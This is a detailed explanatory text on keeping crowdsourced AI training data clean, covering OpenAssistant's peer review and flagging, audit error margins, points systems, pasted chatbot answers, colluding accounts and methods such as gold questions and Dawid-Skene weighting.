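Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, checked votes by hand instead. Their site lets researchers compare AI answers to questions about scientific literature. Three of the paper's authors each reviewed 50 votes from the wider research community and found 17 of the 150 too far outside their expertise to judge. Of the other 133, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 (9.0%) wrong, meaning that most reviewers would probably disagree. Counting the debatable votes as bad would raise the rate to 26%. Only one person reviewed each vote, and the reviewers had an interest in the site's success, but of the recent figures, these results are the closest to a rate of bad preference labels.

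Thumbs ratings have a different problem, which is that very few people leave them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website that writes AI reviews of research papers. Its anonymous users voted on 690 of 27,587 comments (2.5%), with 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes. A language model classified the downvotes by likely reason and attributed 71% to false criticisms, nitpicks or unreasonable demands for detail. That suggests most downvoters had a real complaint, though this method would have trouble identifying a troll who downvoted a weak comment. When so few people vote, one person can also distort the results. A user who downvoted 30 more comments for fun would have supplied nearly a tenth of all downvotes.

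### Estimating a rate by audit

A project can estimate its own rate by drawing a random sample of messages and having careful people judge them. Suppose auditors judge 400 messages and call 36 of them, or 9%, bad. For a share $p$ in a random sample of $n$ messages, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{400}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. If the same auditors judged the whole dataset, they would probably call between 6.2% and 11.8% of it bad. Halving the margin takes four times as many messages, and a margin of one point would take about 3,150.

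The auditors also make mistakes. Say that they catch 80% of bad messages and wrongly condemn 5% of good ones. If $t$ is the true share of bad messages, the share they call bad is

$$0.09 = 0.80\,t + 0.05\,(1 - t)$$

which gives

$$t = \frac{0.09 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} \approx 0.053$$

The true rate is about 5.3%, well below the 9% that the auditors reported. The sample had about 21 bad messages and 379 good ones. The auditors caught 17 of the bad messages but also marked 19 good ones as bad, so more than half of the messages they flagged were fine. Good messages are so much more common than bad ones that even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms.

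The correction also widens the margin of error from 2.8 points to 3.7 (2.8 divided by 0.75), so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 9.1%, even if the auditors' own error rates are known exactly.

The auditors' error rates usually aren't known, and the rate at which they mark good messages as bad matters most. If they mark 2% of good messages as bad instead of 5%, the estimate rises to 9.0%. If they mark 8% as bad, it falls to 1.4%. The share of bad messages they catch has less effect. Catching 60% would give an estimate of 7.3%, and catching 95% would give 4.4%. A project can measure both rates by mixing in messages that it has already examined carefully, but it needs plenty of good ones. If auditors mark five out of 100 known good messages as bad, their true error rate could still be anything from about 2% to 11%, which is too wide a range to be much use here.

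The SciArena audit by Zhao and colleagues covered 133 votes, so its 9.0% estimate has a margin of error of 4.9 points. If its reviewers had made mistakes at the rates assumed above, the corrected estimate would be 5.4%, plus or minus 6.5 points, and the true rate could be close to zero.

These margins assume that each message is a separate draw, and bad messages tend to come in bunches. If one in a conversation is abusive, the next probably is too. For their experiments, Ju and colleagues labelled 527 messages from only 81 conversations, so their sample contained much less independent evidence than its size suggests. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the margin by

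$$\sqrt{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of messages per conversation and $\rho$ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 400 messages from 40 conversations and a $\rho$ of 0.3, the 2.8-point margin grows to 5.4. Taking one message from each of 400 conversations avoids most of the problem, and taking them from 400 different contributors is better still, although the project must then give more weight to the people who wrote more. Otherwise it will have estimated the share of bad contributors, which can be very different from the share of bad messages.

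The measured rate of bad contributions also depends on where the sample comes from. A sample of accepted messages shows how many bad ones got past screening, while a sample of all submissions shows how many people sent in. A project that deletes its rejected messages can measure only how many got past screening.

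## Peer review and flagging: the OpenAssistant procedure

OpenAssistant's moderators could not read everything volunteers wrote, so the project had volunteers judge one another's messages before accepting them. People wrote about 153,000 of the messages in the first release but completed over 625,000 tasks, so roughly three in four tasks involved labelling or ranking messages rather than writing them.

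LAION's *Get Message Tree State*, a page of the site's technical documentation, lists ten states for a conversation tree. A successful tree passes through prompt review, a lottery, growth, ranking and scoring before it is ready for export. It may also wait in a backlog before ranking. The other three states are for trees that fail at scoring, trees that the site aborts for low quality, and trees that a moderator halts.

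### From prompt to finished tree

When someone submits a prompt, such as "How long should I boil an egg?", the site shows it to three other volunteers, who label it. The project's guidelines define a spam prompt as one that people are unlikely to use to start a conversation with an assistant. If the labels indicate spam or unsuitable content, the site aborts the conversation tree that starts from the prompt. Köpf and colleagues consider this step especially important because several dozen later tasks can depend on one prompt.

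Accepted prompts enter a lottery because volunteers wrote far more of them than the site could develop. In the second release, 44,550 prompts were still waiting, which at three reviews each amounts to about 134,000 reviews of prompts nobody had answered. The project published the accepted prompts separately, so this effort was not all wasted. Still, a project short of reviewers could hold the lottery first and review only the prompts it draws.

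Once a prompt is selected, volunteers extend the conversation. Under the published settings, each user message gets up to two assistant replies, and each assistant reply gets one user reply. The target is nine messages: a prompt, two answers, a follow-up question to each answer, and two answers to each follow-up.

Three volunteers reviewed each reply after reading the conversation so far. They said whether it was spam, which for a reply meant unrelated text that contributed nothing. For an assistant reply, they also said whether it was a bad answer, for instance because it contained wrong information or ignored part of the request. Reviewers could also mark a reply as being in the wrong language, inappropriate, hateful or sexual, or as containing personal information, and moderators checked those cases. They also rated qualities such as politeness and creativity on five-point scales. Reviewers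 were asked for the full set of labels on every assistant reply but on only about a tenth of user replies, which was a sensible way to save effort because the model would imitate only the assistant's side.

LAION's *Classifying an assistant reply* told reviewers to skip an answer if they could not tell whether it was accurate. It also told them to penalise answers written by chatbots, but warned that automatic detectors can miss chatbot text or flag human writing. The site searched for phrases such as "as a large language model" and removed the messages that contained them. This would catch only people who pasted chatbot output without reading it.

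When the tree has finished growing, volunteers rank the assistant replies to each message. The guidelines put correct answers first, admissions of ignorance next and wrong answers last. The site collects three rankings, merges them and marks the tree as ready for export.

| Setting | Published value |
|---|---|
| Reviews per prompt or reply | 3 |
| Acceptance threshold | 0.6 |
| Red flags before automatic deletion | more than 4 |
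| Skipped requests for a reply before the site halts the tree | more than 25 |
| Rankings per reply | 3 |
| Trees growing at once | at most 100 |
| Unfinished tasks per person | at most 8 within five minutes |

These were the settings when the paper appeared. The project changed them during collection, and many earlier trees have three replies to a message instead of two.

The red-flag and skip rules work without a moderator. The site deletes a reply that gets more than four red flags, or aborts the whole tree if the flagged message is the opening prompt. When more than 25 people decline to reply to a message, the site stops the tree and marks it "halted by moderator". This rule may therefore have stopped some of the trees counted as halted by moderators, perhaps because the question was too hard or too dull to answer.

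### What the acceptance score measures

The paper gives the acceptance threshold without the formula for the score. The released records fit a simple one:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{reviewers who marked the message as spam}}{\text{all reviewers}}$$

With three reviewers, two must object to reject a message, because one objection gives a score of 0.67, above the threshold of 0.6, and two give 0.33. Any threshold between 0.34 and 0.66 would have the same effect, so the exact figure matters only if the number of reviews changes. Wrong-language labels probably lower the score too, given how often OpenAssistant deleted messages for a wrong language tag.

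Open Assistant's *oasst data*, the guide to the project's data files, explains that the files store each label as a value and a count of the people who gave it. Some accepted messages have more spam labels than the formula should allow, probably because volunteers could label any message at any time, even after the site had accepted it.

The formula does not include answer quality. The answer "Three hours, lid off" would pass if reviewers followed the guidelines closely and labeled it a bad answer instead of spam.

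Some irrelevant replies passed review. In early February 2023, a volunteer asked for a simple explanation of contrastive learning, a method of training AI models. One of the three accepted replies was a request for a formal letter introducing Jeff Bezos to a customer. Its author had probably mistaken the task for writing a new prompt. Half of those who labelled the reply called it spam, fifteen people gave it a thumbs-down and three raised red flags, but deletion required five red flags. Another volunteer, playing the user, then complained that the answer had nothing to do with the question. Someone replied with another unrelated request, which the site rejected after two of three reviewers marked it as spam.

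Another tree, begun a day later, is about monopsony, a market with only one buyer. One account answered a question there with advice about organising computer code and, an hour later, answered another with remarks on the descendants of the painter Bouguereau. Both replies passed review. The account may have been pasting in answers meant for other conversations, but three reviewers looking at one message have no reason to notice the pattern.

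These examples come from only a few trees in the project's first weeks, so they can't show how common such leaks were. For all three accepted replies, most of the people who answered the "bad answer" question said yes, and the released files include those labels. Anyone training on the data could easily use them to drop replies that passed only because they weren't spam. The rankings can help too, since volunteers ranked both the Bezos letter and the advice on code last among the replies to the same message.

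### How much spam gets through

The leak rate is the share of bad messages that pass a screen. Suppose each reviewer has a chance $m$ of missing a spam message, independently of the others. The message passes if all three miss it or if only one objects:

$$\text{leak rate} = m^3 + 3m^2(1 - m)$$

If three reviewers each independently miss 20% of spam and the majority decides, 10.4% of spam gets through, about half the rate for a single reviewer. All three reviewers miss 0.8% of spam, and exactly two miss another 9.6%.

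If 30% of reviewers approve everything and the others still miss 20% of spam, the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses spam rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the leak rate rises to 41%. Careless reviewing is a realistic worry, since even among the committed contributors who answered the project's survey, about 41% agreed that the tasks were repetitive.

Reviewers also reject some good messages. If each careful reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of them, two out of three will object to only 0.7%. When 9 of every 100 submissions are spam, careful reviewers would accept about 0.9 spam messages and 90.3 good ones, so about 1% of accepted messages would be spam. If 30% of reviewers accepted everything, that share would be 3.9%.

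The table compares OpenAssistant's rule with three alternatives under the same assumptions. In the last alternative, a message with one objection goes to two more reviewers, and the site rejects it if either objects.

| Rule for rejection | Spam accepted, careful reviewers | Good messages rejected, careful reviewers | Spam accepted, 30% wave everything through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three object | 10.4% | 0.7% | 41% |
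| Three of five object | 5.8% | 0.1% | 39% |
| Any of three objects | 0.8% | 14.3% | 9% |
| Two of three, with extra reviews after one objection | 1.2% | 2.0% | 15% |

Adding two reviewers to every message almost halves the leak rate if everyone is careful, but it barely helps if many are not. Treating any objection as a veto stops most spam, but it also rejects one good message in seven and lets any malicious reviewer delete messages. The last rule, which adds reviews only after an objection, looks like the best compromise. It cuts the leak rate by nearly 90% when reviewers are careful, and it needs only about 0.26 extra reviews per message on average because most messages draw no objection.

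These figures are correct only if reviewers make their mistakes independently. They often won't, because what fools or amuses one person is likely to fool or amuse the next. Suppose a fifth of the spam is good jokes, which each reviewer lets through 80% of the time, and the rest is obvious spam, which each lets through 5% of the time. The average miss rate is still 20%, but the leak rate under OpenAssistant's rule rises from 10.4% to 18.5%, and nearly all of the spam that leaks is jokes. Adding reviewers would not help catch the jokes, since most people let them pass.

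The instruction to skip difficult answers can also let more bad answers through. It keeps honest people from guessing, but people who approve everything have no reason to skip. If 30% of reviewers approve everything and half of the careful reviewers skip a technical answer, the careless reviewers will supply 46% of its completed reviews. Even if the remaining careful reviewers miss only 20% of bad answers, about 60% would get through. Sending technical answers to people who have said they know the subject could reduce this problem.

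OpenAssistant did not publish its reviewers' miss rate, so 20% is an assumption. A project can measure its own leak rate by planting known spam in the review queue, counting how much gets accepted, and then removing the planted messages. With 200 planted messages and a leak rate of about 10%, the margin of error is around 4 percentage points.

### Merging the rankings

Open Assistant planned from the start for unreliable and possibly malicious rankers, and called for several independent votes on each set of replies. Tideman's method, also called ranked pairs, combines these votes into one ranking. It counts how many rankers prefer each reply to each other reply, then sorts these pairwise results from strongest to weakest. Starting with the strongest, it accepts each result unless doing so would create a cycle with those already accepted, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The accepted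 results determine the final order.

Suppose the replies to the egg question are "seven minutes" (A), "I'm not sure" (B) and "three hours" (C). Two volunteers who follow the guidelines rank them A, B, C, and a troll ranks them C, B, A.

| Pair | Careful volunteers | Troll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 for A | 1 for B | A wins 2–1 |
| A and C | 2 for A | 1 for C | A wins 2–1 |
| B and C | 2 for B | 1 for C | B wins 2–1 |

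The merged ranking is A, B, C, the same as it would be without the troll. If two trolls submit C, B, A, the merged ranking becomes C, B, A. Two people acting together, or one person with two accounts, therefore control the outcome whenever the site gives them the same replies to rank.

A single troll can do more when the two careful rankers disagree about a pair of answers, because the troll's vote then decides it. Such disagreement is common. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard, that rate would mean each labeller chose the more widely preferred answer about 84% of the time. A majority of three such labellers would choose the less preferred answer in 7% of pairs. Replacing one of them with someone who clicks at random raises this to 16%, which is no better than asking one careful person. Replacing one with a saboteur who always chooses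 the less preferred answer raises it to 30%.

Three rankings are also too few for the method's main strength, its handling of cycles. With many rankers, it can discard the weakest result in a cycle. But when three people rank three replies, a cycle can occur only if every result is 2–1, so there is no weakest result to discard and the final order depends on how the software breaks ties. When there are only two replies, as under the later settings, the method reduces to a majority vote. A project with three rankers could use simple majorities for each pair and set aside any cycles, with little loss. Keeping the individual rankings is more useful, because a merged order does not show whether a result was 3–0 or 2–1.

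### The project's own test

Köpf and colleagues tested the moderation with Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity and five related qualities. They compared 3,422 deleted messages with 71,359 retained ones in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, leaving out unfinished trees because their messages could still be deleted. The average toxicity score was 4.6% for deleted messages and 1.0% for retained ones. The relative difference was larger for sexually explicit content (1.39% against 0.18%), and deleted messages had higher averages in all six categories.

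Volunteers and moderators clearly removed toxic messages more often than others, but the deleted messages had an average toxicity score of only 4.6%. Since scores are never negative, at most about 9% of these messages can have scored 50% or more. A filter that deleted everything above 50% would therefore have missed at least nine in ten of the deleted messages. Köpf and colleagues likewise conclude that toxicity scores alone are not enough to decide what to delete. They mention factual errors and poor grammar as other possible reasons for deletion. The deleted group also includes harmless replies to deleted messages.

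The averages also don't show how much toxic text remained, and even a large ratio between them is compatible with much of it staying in the dataset. Multiplying each average by the number of messages gives a total toxicity score of about 158 for the deleted group and 705 for the retained group. If the scores were accurate probabilities, more than four-fifths of the toxic messages would still be in the dataset. The scores are probably not that accurate, and tiny scores on tens of thousands of harmless messages add up. Some toxic prompts may also be worth keeping if the reply handles them well.

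The test provides almost no evidence about subtle errors. A polite paragraph with the wrong boiling time, an invented citation or a bug in its code gets a toxicity score near zero whether volunteers delete it or keep it. These errors are also the hardest for reviewers to catch, because they may have to look something up. Only an expert audit of accepted answers could show how many of these errors remain.

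### Peer validation in other volunteer projects

Peer review works better when the reviewer's task is easier. Mozilla's Common Voice collects recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud and asks other volunteers whether each recording matches its sentence. Anyone who speaks the language can decide that in a few seconds. Reviewing an answer about contrastive learning takes longer and requires some knowledge of the subject, so reviewers are more tempted to approve it unread.

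Common Voice also uses its reviewers' time more efficiently. It accepts a recording after two votes in favour and rejects it after two against, so a third person votes only if the first two disagree. This gives the same verdicts as always collecting three votes. At the error rates assumed earlier for careful reviewers, with 9% of submissions bad, it would take about 2.1 votes per item on average instead of three. OpenAssistant could have saved nearly a third of its acceptance reviews this way, though it would also have collected fewer quality ratings.

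Cohere's Aya project, which released questions and answers in 65 languages in 2024, let volunteers edit one another's contributions as well as rate them. Editing suits answers that are mostly right, because a reviewer can correct one wrong figure in a good explanation. OpenAssistant's reviewers could only accept such an answer, give it a low rating or reject it along with everything beneath it. An edit can also spoil a good answer, so someone else needs to review the new version.

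## Accounts, points and moderators

A project must know which contributions came from the same person to notice that someone has pasted nonsense into ten conversations, so it has to decide early whether contributors need a lasting identity. OpenAssistant gave its volunteers accounts, points and leaderboards, while France's compar:IA lets anyone vote without registering.

### Voting without an account

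Visitors to compar:IA can start typing as soon as they tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data. Termignon and colleagues chose this design so that people with no technical background would take part. By February 2026 the site had counted more than 300,000 unique visitors, compared with OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers, though OpenAssistant required much more of them.

The volunteer project Aya provides better evidence that registration puts people off. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that contributors at first had to sign in through Discord, a chat service that few people use in some countries. When the project added Google accounts as an alternative, registrations jumped in several new countries.

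Anonymity also leaves compar:IA with less personal data to protect, and nobody can lose standing there for having unusual taste. But it rules out most screening of individual voters. The site could detect twenty votes within a minute in one session, but it can't enforce a lasting ban, limit one person's share of the dataset, or find and remove a saboteur's votes from earlier visits. It also has no data on voters' ages or occupations, so it can't correct for some groups voting more than others.

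Termignon and colleagues describe a filter for personal data but no screen for spam, trolling or repeated votes. They acknowledge that some people may vote without reading both replies, which makes individual votes less reliable. Hiding the models' names until after the vote partly protects against people who want a particular model to win, but it doesn't protect against careless voting.

Accounts would probably help compar:IA less than they helped OpenAssistant. OpenAssistant's volunteers completed about 46 tasks each on average, while compar:IA's 250,000 votes come to fewer than one per visitor. Most compar:IA accounts would therefore have too few votes to judge, and accounts would mainly help with the heaviest users. Termignon and colleagues say that optional accounts may come later, but trolls could still vote without logging in.

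A project can filter out some bad votes without requiring registration. RSI Arena discards every vote from browsers that mostly voted too fast, although someone can avoid this rule by switching browsers. Blocking internet addresses would be riskier for compar:IA, because a whole school class may share one address.

### Points that depend on other people's judgment

OpenAssistant awarded points for completed tasks, with more for writing an assistant's reply than for writing a prompt. According to Köpf and colleagues, a reply earned a large part of its points only later, if other volunteers decided that it was not spam and ranked it highly. Its author could also lose points if others labelled it as spam or agreed in voting it down. Points raised a contributor's level and counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. In its early plan, OpenAssistant also promised merchandise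 to the top contributors.

Delaying the points is a sensible precaution. If a site awards all the points on submission, fifty careless answers earn as much as fifty good ones. But delayed points are only as reliable as the reviewers, and they matter only to people who care about the leaderboard. Withholding them won't deter a troll who wants to see a joke in the dataset. Köpf and colleagues did not test whether the points improved contributions. The project has ended, according to LAION's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so it won't run that test.

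Aya started with a simpler system and changed it partway through. A contributor got two points for an original question and answer, and up to three for rating and editing an existing one. Those who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions received certificates and project clothing. About halfway through the project, the organisers added a score that also took quality into account:

$$\text{Aya Score} = \max(0,\, Q - 3) \times E \;+\; \frac{T_+}{T} \times C$$

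Here $E$ is the number of edits a person made and $Q$ is the average rating others gave those edits, from 1 (much worse than before) to 5 (much better). $C$ is the number of original examples the person wrote, $T$ is how many of those received feedback, and $T_+$ is how many received positive feedback.

The two halves of the formula treat bad work differently. If others have rated every edit, the first half subtracts 3 from each rating and adds up the results, so an edit rated 5 adds two points and one rated 1 takes two away, as long as the total stays above zero. If others have judged every original example, $T$ equals $C$ and the second half is $T_+$, the number of approved examples, so rejected examples don't lower it. Someone with 90 approvals out of 100 who adds 200 hasty examples, half of them approved, raises this part of the score from 90 to 190.

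Taking away a point for each rejection would cancel that gain, but it wouldn't stop people from earning points faster by pasting answers from a chatbot. Suppose a careful volunteer takes ten minutes per answer and has 95% approved, while someone using a chatbot takes one minute and has 90% approved. At one point per approved answer, the careful volunteer earns 5.7 points an hour before penalties and the chatbot user earns 54. The penalty would have to be more than eight points per rejection for the careful volunteer to come out ahead, and a penalty that large would drive away beginners. A daily limit on how many answers can earn points would work better, as long as people can't easily open second accounts.

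Singh and colleagues report that both the number of contributions and their average length rose after the score appeared. They had no comparison group, and the guidelines also urged people to expand short answers into full sentences, so the score may not have caused the change. Longer answers are also not necessarily better, and contributors can produce them with little effort by using a chatbot. Reviewers approved longer examples somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.27), which gives contributors a reason to write more whether or not the question needs it.

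### The Trollboard and deletion

OpenAssistant's moderators had their own leaderboard, the Trollboard. It ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their contributions had received, combining thousands of judgments into a list of people whose work a moderator should read. Volunteers could report messages on the website or in the project's chat server. Köpf and colleagues say the Trollboard effectively made up for the small number of moderators, but they give no figures for how many of the listed users were trolls or how many trolls it missed.

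A list that ranks people by total complaints can mislead moderators. Someone who has written 2,000 messages, 2% of which drew a complaint, has 40 complaints and ranks above a troll with 20 complaints about 25 messages. Ranking by complaint rate can also mislead, because a newcomer whose only message drew a complaint would rank first, at 100%. Showing moderators both numbers and the messages themselves avoids most of these mistakes.

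Moderators could delete a single message or, because the site had accounts, everything a user had written. Deleting everything is quick and removes bad messages that reviewers missed, such as those from an account that answered questions about monopsony with advice on computer code.

Deleting a message also removes the replies beneath it, so a mass deletion can destroy other people's work. If a banned user had written one of the two replies to the opening prompt in each of 100 finished trees, up to 300 messages by other people would be deleted too. A moderator should check a sample of the user's older messages before deleting them all, because some people do good work for weeks before they get bored or start pasting text from elsewhere. OpenAssistant marked deleted messages and left them out of training exports but kept them in its database, so a mistaken deletion did not have to be permanent.

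### Pasted chatbot answers

ChatGPT was already popular when OpenAssistant collected its data, and volunteers could use it to earn points easily. The guidelines prohibited pasting text from other sources, including ChatGPT. The project banned people it caught doing this and deleted their contributions. It also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but acknowledged that these measures could not remove all ChatGPT text.

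The phrase search could also catch honest writers. OpenAssistant's guidelines asked anyone answering a question about medicine, law or chemistry to warn that, as a language model, the assistant could be wrong. A volunteer who followed them might use nearly the same words as ChatGPT. A match is a good reason to read a message, but not enough to ban its author.

Chatbot-generated submissions are a problem even when they are correct, because a model trained on them learns to imitate the chatbot, including its errors and habits of style, rather than the human writing the project set out to collect. Aya barred contributors from submitting text generated by a language model.

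In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 paid contributors in the United States in July and August 2025 and recorded when they copied and pasted. They suspected chatbot use if a person admitted it, pasted text at least once for every open question, or both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere. They suspected 8% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific, compared with 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks.

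The researchers could not confirm either figure because they had no independent record of who had used a chatbot. Only four of the 50 people on Prolific were suspected of using one, so the rate of suspected use there could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. But the gap between the sites is far too large to be chance. All participants needed an approval rate above 98% on earlier tasks, and those on Mechanical Turk also needed at least 100 approved tasks. A good reputation therefore provided very little protection on Mechanical Turk, perhaps because people who post tasks there approve most work without checking it closely.

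Other research suggests that the problem is widespread. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found markedly more AI-generated answers in online surveys from after 2022 than in earlier ones. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed chatbot text. This figure doesn't show what share of the answers came from chatbots, and some of the other 56 researchers had probably missed chatbot text in theirs.

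There is much less evidence on volunteers, who aren't paid but may earn points. The respondents to that survey of researchers are closer to volunteers in one respect, since they came through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts instead of a paid work site. Nine of the 155 (5.8%) said they had used generative AI for parts of their answers. Velutharambath and colleagues had not asked them to avoid it, and researchers who study language technology may use it more than most people. A volunteer project that offers no rewards can still expect some pasted text.

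Among the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot text, 28 cited unusually fast answers as a sign. But Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference was not statistically significant. A minimum time per task may catch random clicking, but it would probably miss many people who paste in chatbot answers.

Blocking paste altogether is not a good solution either, because people who don't want to write an answer seem to find other ways to avoid it. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot. They also found that 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. The site recorded no typing for 13.7%, which suggests that they had altered or switched off the page's scripts.

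Asking people not to use AI takes much less effort. Among Prolific participants, none of the 50 who were asked showed signs of chatbot use, compared with four of the 50 who weren't asked. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but the request is only one sentence long and does little harm.

A project with accounts would probably benefit most from recording paste events, telling contributors that it does so, and looking at each person's history. One pasted answer may be a quotation, code, or something the author wrote in another program. Sixty long pasted answers in an afternoon, on subjects from tax law to organic chemistry, are much more suspicious. This approach won't catch someone who uses software that imitates typing, so moderators will still need to read the work of the most productive contributors.

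### How people get around accounts

A banned user can easily open a new account through free Discord or Google sign-in, and loses only their points and level. A project can discourage this by withholding influence from new accounts, for example by not counting their reviews until ten of their own contributions have passed. But Aya's annotators contributed on only five days on average, so a long trial period would waste much of the work that honest people do before they leave. It makes more sense to collect new users' reviews from the start and decide later whether to count them.

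Friends, or one person with several accounts, can also approve one another's work. Suppose three friends do this on a site that chooses three reviewers at random from the other active contributors in the same language. Two approvals are enough to pass a message, as they were on OpenAssistant. The table gives the chance that, when one friend submits a message, the other two are both among its reviewers.

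| Active contributors in the language | Chance that both friends review the message |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.015% |
| 15 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 30% |

Random assignment is a weak defence unless the language community is large, and the median language in Aya had only 15 annotators. Aya also showed reviewers the name of the person who had made an edit, which lets friends and rivals recognise each other's work. A project can hide names until the review is finished at no extra expense.

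OpenAssistant let volunteers label messages that the site had not assigned to them, so friends could find and upvote each other's replies. A hostile group could also downvote someone's replies, and five accounts acting together could trigger automatic deletion by raising red flags. Points and moderation lists would be safer if they counted only labels from assigned tasks.

Shared internet addresses can help moderators find such groups. In a survey by Xu and Malkin, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related addresses, while none of the Prolific participants did. Xu and Malkin take this as a possible sign of coordination. People at the same university or company may also have related addresses, so a moderator could check whether those accounts keep approving one another.

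Heavy contributors can do as much damage without breaking any rules. One Aya contributor, who had apparently misunderstood the task, submitted 3,684 examples in English, Somali and Arabic in the wrong format, with part of a passage as the question and the rest as the answer. That number equals 1.8% of the final dataset and is far above the 1,000 contributions that earned a reward. Singh and colleagues cite the case as a reason they needed systematic review. Checking everyone's first 20 contributions by hand would probably have caught the mistake early.

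In 12 of Aya's languages, the five most active annotators made all the contributions. In Zulu and Sindhi, one person wrote all the original examples and made all the edits, so nobody else corrected their work. Limiting each person's share would stop a few people from dominating the data in a large language, but it could remove a small language from the dataset entirely. For small languages, it is better to find one outside speaker, paid or volunteer, to check a sample.

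A system that relies on votes can punish sincere contributors for unpopular views. Among those who answered OpenAssistant's survey, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. Köpf and colleagues warn that the data probably over-represents the values of the most active users. The guidelines told volunteers not to judge messages by their personal beliefs, but a down-vote doesn't show whether the voter followed that rule. Someone who writes careful answers that most of these volunteers dislike could lose points and rise up the Trollboard alongside people posting spam. Moderators can tell this contributor from a spammer fairly easily if the list shows spam labels and down-votes separately and they read the messages before acting.

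## Finding unreliable contributors after collection

When someone clicks at random through 40 comparisons, each vote may look reasonable on its own, but the 40 together are usually suspicious. Once collection ends, a project can review each person's whole record and estimate how often they were right by comparing their labels with known answers, other people's labels, their own earlier labels or a model's predictions.

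### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer, mixed in with the ordinary ones. Suppose a site gives everyone 20 gold comparisons and trusts those who get at least 15 right. Someone who clicks at random passes about 2% of the time, while a careful person who answers 90% of comparisons correctly passes 99% of the time. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, about 5% of random clickers would pass and 7% of careful people would fail.

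Twenty gold questions is a lot for volunteers. OpenAssistant volunteers completed about 46 tasks each on average, and the median voter on 3D Arena cast eight votes. Gold questions therefore work best for heavy contributors, who also influence the dataset most.

For preference data, a gold question needs an answer that nearly everyone would accept. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, add that it should look like an ordinary task, and they recommend using a few tens to a hundred. To find candidates, they ran a reward model on preference pairs and picked those where it was most confident. In the most confident tenth of pairs, the model's prediction matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried. They suggest having experts check the candidates, which seems essential because a reward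 model can be confident and wrong.

They also tested these realistic gold questions on 90 paid annotators, against a common survey check that gives an instruction such as "Please select the first option", which someone who is barely reading can still spot. For each kind of check, they compared how accurately people answered the ordinary questions if they got every check right and if they missed at least one. The difference in accuracy was larger with the gold questions.

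### Agreement with other contributors

Suppose three people compare answers A and B, and their accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The most accurate person chooses A and the other two choose B, so a majority vote gives B. But if A is really better, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03. Assuming that A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand and that people make mistakes independently, the probability that A is better is

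$$\frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.03} \approx 86\%$$

Weighting each vote by the log-odds of the voter's accuracy $a$ gives the same result:

$$\text{weight} = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 |

A gets 2.20 and B gets 0.41. Putting the difference of 1.79 into the logistic function gives 86% again. The person with an accuracy of 0.5 is guessing, so that vote has zero weight.

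Someone who is wrong nine times out of ten has a negative weight, so their vote for B is strong evidence for A. If the third voter were wrong that often, their vote for B would raise the probability that A is better to 98%. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) found the same pattern in simulations, where annotators who flipped half their labels were the least informative and those who flipped nearly all were as informative as those who flipped almost none.

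In practice, a project doesn't know anyone's accuracy in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate it without knowing the true answers. Their problem was medical records, which contain errors of measurement. The procedure usually runs as follows:

1. Take the majority label as a first guess at the truth for each item.
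2. Compare each person's labels with these guesses to estimate that person's transition matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each possible true label, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A full matrix is more useful than a single accuracy figure. If a tenth of messages are unsafe, someone who marks everything safe is right 90% of the time, but the two rows of their matrix are identical, so the method gives their labels no weight.

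*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting in a simulation with three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often. The advantage fell to about three points without adversarial annotators, and rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. A simpler rule, which weighted people by reliability but let the weights level off, did no better than majority voting with three votes per item. The simulated annotators made their mistakes independently, as Dawid and Skene's method assumes, so real data would probably show a smaller gain.

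In practice, contributors' mistakes often aren't independent. If one person runs five accounts that always vote the same way, the method may rate all five as highly accurate because they agree with one another, and mark down the honest people who disagree with them. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) warns that this kind of dependence can be particularly harmful. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) presents a way to find such adversaries from their responses alone, but it assumes that they can't react to honest people's answers, which may not hold on a site where everyone can see the votes.

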